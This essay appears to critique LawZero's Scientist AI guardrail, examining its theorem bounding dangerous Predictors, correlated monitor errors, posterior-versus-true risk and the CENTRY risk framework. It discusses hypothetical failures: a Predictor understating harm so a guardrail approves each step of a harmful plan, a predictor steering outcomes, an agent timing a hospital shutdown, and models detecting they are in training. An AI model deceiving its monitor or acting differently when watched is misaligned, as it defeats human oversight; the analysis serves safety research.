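Suppose training produced a Predictor that understated harm again and again in just the way a long harmful plan required. The guardrail would then approve each step. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* tries to show that this is very unlikely. It classes a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. Grouping Predictors into bands with similar training loss, it proves that

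P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines because the theorem assumes that a finite C exists. The difficult claim is that C and R are small, which the researchers support with informal arguments. They expect C to be small because training would never reward a Predictor for what happens after it answers, so it would give dangerous Predictors no advantage. They expect R to be small because a harmful plan needs many errors that fit together.

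Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. If a Predictor had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each reply, its chance of approving all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They call this figure illustrative and say the theorem does not assume independence. The figure is still a poor guide to R. If the Predictor had a 1% chance of holding one mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, its chance of approving all 10,000 replies could also be 1%. Monitors' errors on real tasks are often correlated in this way.

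Untrained Predictors are also a problem. A network that answers about 50% to everything gives the same probability of harm whether or not an action goes ahead. The excess is therefore zero, and a guardrail with any threshold clearly above zero would approve every action, without any coordination. For a system that vets a chatbot's replies, R could then be close to 1 in the bands where training starts, which would make the bound useless. The paper argues that starting near 50% can help, because a Predictor would have to give a harm a low probability to miss it, but the paper's guardrail compares two probabilities instead of checking whether one is high. An appendix bounds each band separately, which might avoid the problem once training has moved on to bands with lower loss.

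Nobody can compute C or R in practice. The researchers suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Safe according to the posterior

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the true risk. It doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, or the safety of agents that developers build around the Predictor. The researchers say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

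In the hospital example, a Predictor that estimated the risk at 0.6% would match the posterior exactly. It would have made no error by the theorem's standard, even if the third theory were true and the real risk were 50%.

The earlier rules would have handled this case better. The set rule with a small α gives 50%, while the newer guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior average, so the 2024 bounds don't directly apply to it. A developer could compensate with a stricter limit. The average is at least the true theory's weight times the risk that theory predicts, so if the weight is 1%, blocking every action with a true risk above 1% would require a limit of 0.01% on the average. But the developer doesn't know which theory is true, so doesn't know its weight.

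Safety over a whole deployment needs another assumption, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the odds of harm by 10%. Each has an excess of about 0.095, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the guardrail allows it. If the effects multiply, a risk of one in a million grows to about 1.4%. The researchers therefore assume that the guardrail keeps the total within its limit when it uses the exact posterior. They say developers must check this assumption for each deployment, and suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget shared across its answers.

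### Where an estimate of unseen harm comes from

Even if the data contain no catastrophe, the posterior can draw on records of other events. Suppose the dataset includes ten hospital computer failures caused by storms, and one of these failures led to a death. Updating the three theories on those records changes their weights from 90%, 9% and 1% to about 10%, 89% and 1%. The average risk rises from 0.6% to 1.4%. The estimate now rests partly on evidence, even though no AI system in this example has shut down a hospital.

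The update assumes that a shutdown by an AI agent affects patients the same way as one caused by a storm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* generalizes this kind of assumption by requiring every future event to share a causal mechanism with something in the past. That is reasonable for a catastrophe made of familiar steps, such as theft, power failure and poisoning, but an agent, unlike a storm, might time the shutdown to do the most damage.

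Where no such evidence exists, the prior determines the theories' relative weights. The researchers suggest a prior that favours theories with short descriptions. Under this prior, each additional bit of description typically halves a theory's weight, so a theory that needs 20 more bits to describe a hidden danger starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same theory without it. A harmless log that both theories fit equally well doesn't change that ratio.

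They also expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan, and argue from this that dangerous Predictors are rare. Such a prior would also lead to low posterior estimates of such harms, unless other data supported them. Low estimates may be right for most elaborate disasters, but the guardrail is meant to catch those for which they are wrong.

More computing power would not help here. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* presents the approach as attractive because estimators with more computing power can converge on the true posterior without unlimited data. In the hospital example, they would converge on 0.6%.

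### Answers to objections

A system trained to predict well might try to make its predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. To prevent this, LawZero proposes training the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. If people later record those effects, the records can be added to the data only for a separate training run.

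The safety paper expresses this as a symmetry that the training process must have. In its example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast affects the direction. A Predictor with the required symmetry could not steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 would require an equal pull towards −5. The researchers acknowledge that it could still steer the number to 0, since 0 is its own mirror image.

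The guardrail needs accurate predictions of what would happen if the system released a particular answer or stayed silent. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that ensuring this accuracy remains an open problem. They are less worried about the component that proposes explanations, because the Predictor checks its suggestions. A misleading or self-serving explanation does no damage if the Predictor judges it neutrally.

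Another objection is that the Predictor might contain information about a danger that its answers don't reveal. The researchers reply that the Explainer must put its reasoning into words and the Predictor then assigns each statement a probability, so a misleading explanation should produce inconsistencies that training penalises. They admit that this doesn't cover information the network never expresses in words.

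Most text consists of claims, so a Predictor might learn what experts would say about a danger instead of whether it is real. The design therefore requires the Explainer to consider whether each claim is true when explaining why someone made it. The researchers expect the Explainer to favor facts because a single fact can explain many people's statements. But an error that all the experts share could explain their statements just as well, as with the careful but mistaken reviewer whose opinions a probe can't distinguish from the truth. Direct measurements, if they exist, could expose the error.

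A Predictor built from an existing language model might inherit habits that consistency training would preserve. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tried seven consistency methods on 108 models deliberately given bad behaviour, and the results varied greatly. They did not test the Scientist AI, whose Predictor starts from random weights. This avoids inherited habits, but LawZero then has to build the Predictor's knowledge from scratch, using data sorted into facts and claims.

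### Tests so far

Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing the components at increasing scales. The July 2026 safety paper leaves empirical validation to future work, and in November Be Giant described the guardrail as still under construction. The slot-machine experiment is therefore still the main published test of the underlying idea, and it used exact calculations on a tiny problem.

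The experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tested whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence they were reading when researchers disturbed their internal activations. The models did this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods disturb activations in a similar way, the researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to detect that it is in training. That would matter for any guardrail whose developers judge it by its behaviour during training, but the experiment provides no evidence about how well a Predictor estimates harm.

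### CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, also use Bayesian updating to estimate risk without a label at every step. Their framework infers hidden risk levels for a deployed system's data, hardware and models from the system's interactions. It is trained to fit the observed behaviour while staying close to a prior, which can include expert knowledge about each component. When the estimated risks exceed a budget, the framework changes how the system uses those components.

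Banerjee and Raju prove guarantees about staying within the budget and how quickly the framework detects problems, each under stated assumptions. However, CENTRY does not directly measure the size of a harm or the probability of harmful outcomes. Banerjee and Raju say someone must calibrate harm and set acceptable budgets for the domain before its ratings can be used in practice. They also caution that behaviour alone may not reveal how much risk comes from each component.

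Developers lack that calibration for an unprecedented catastrophe. If they took a rating of 0.2 to mean a risk of one in a million when it meant one in a thousand, CENTRY could keep the rating within its budget while the true risk was 1,000 times what they had agreed to accept.
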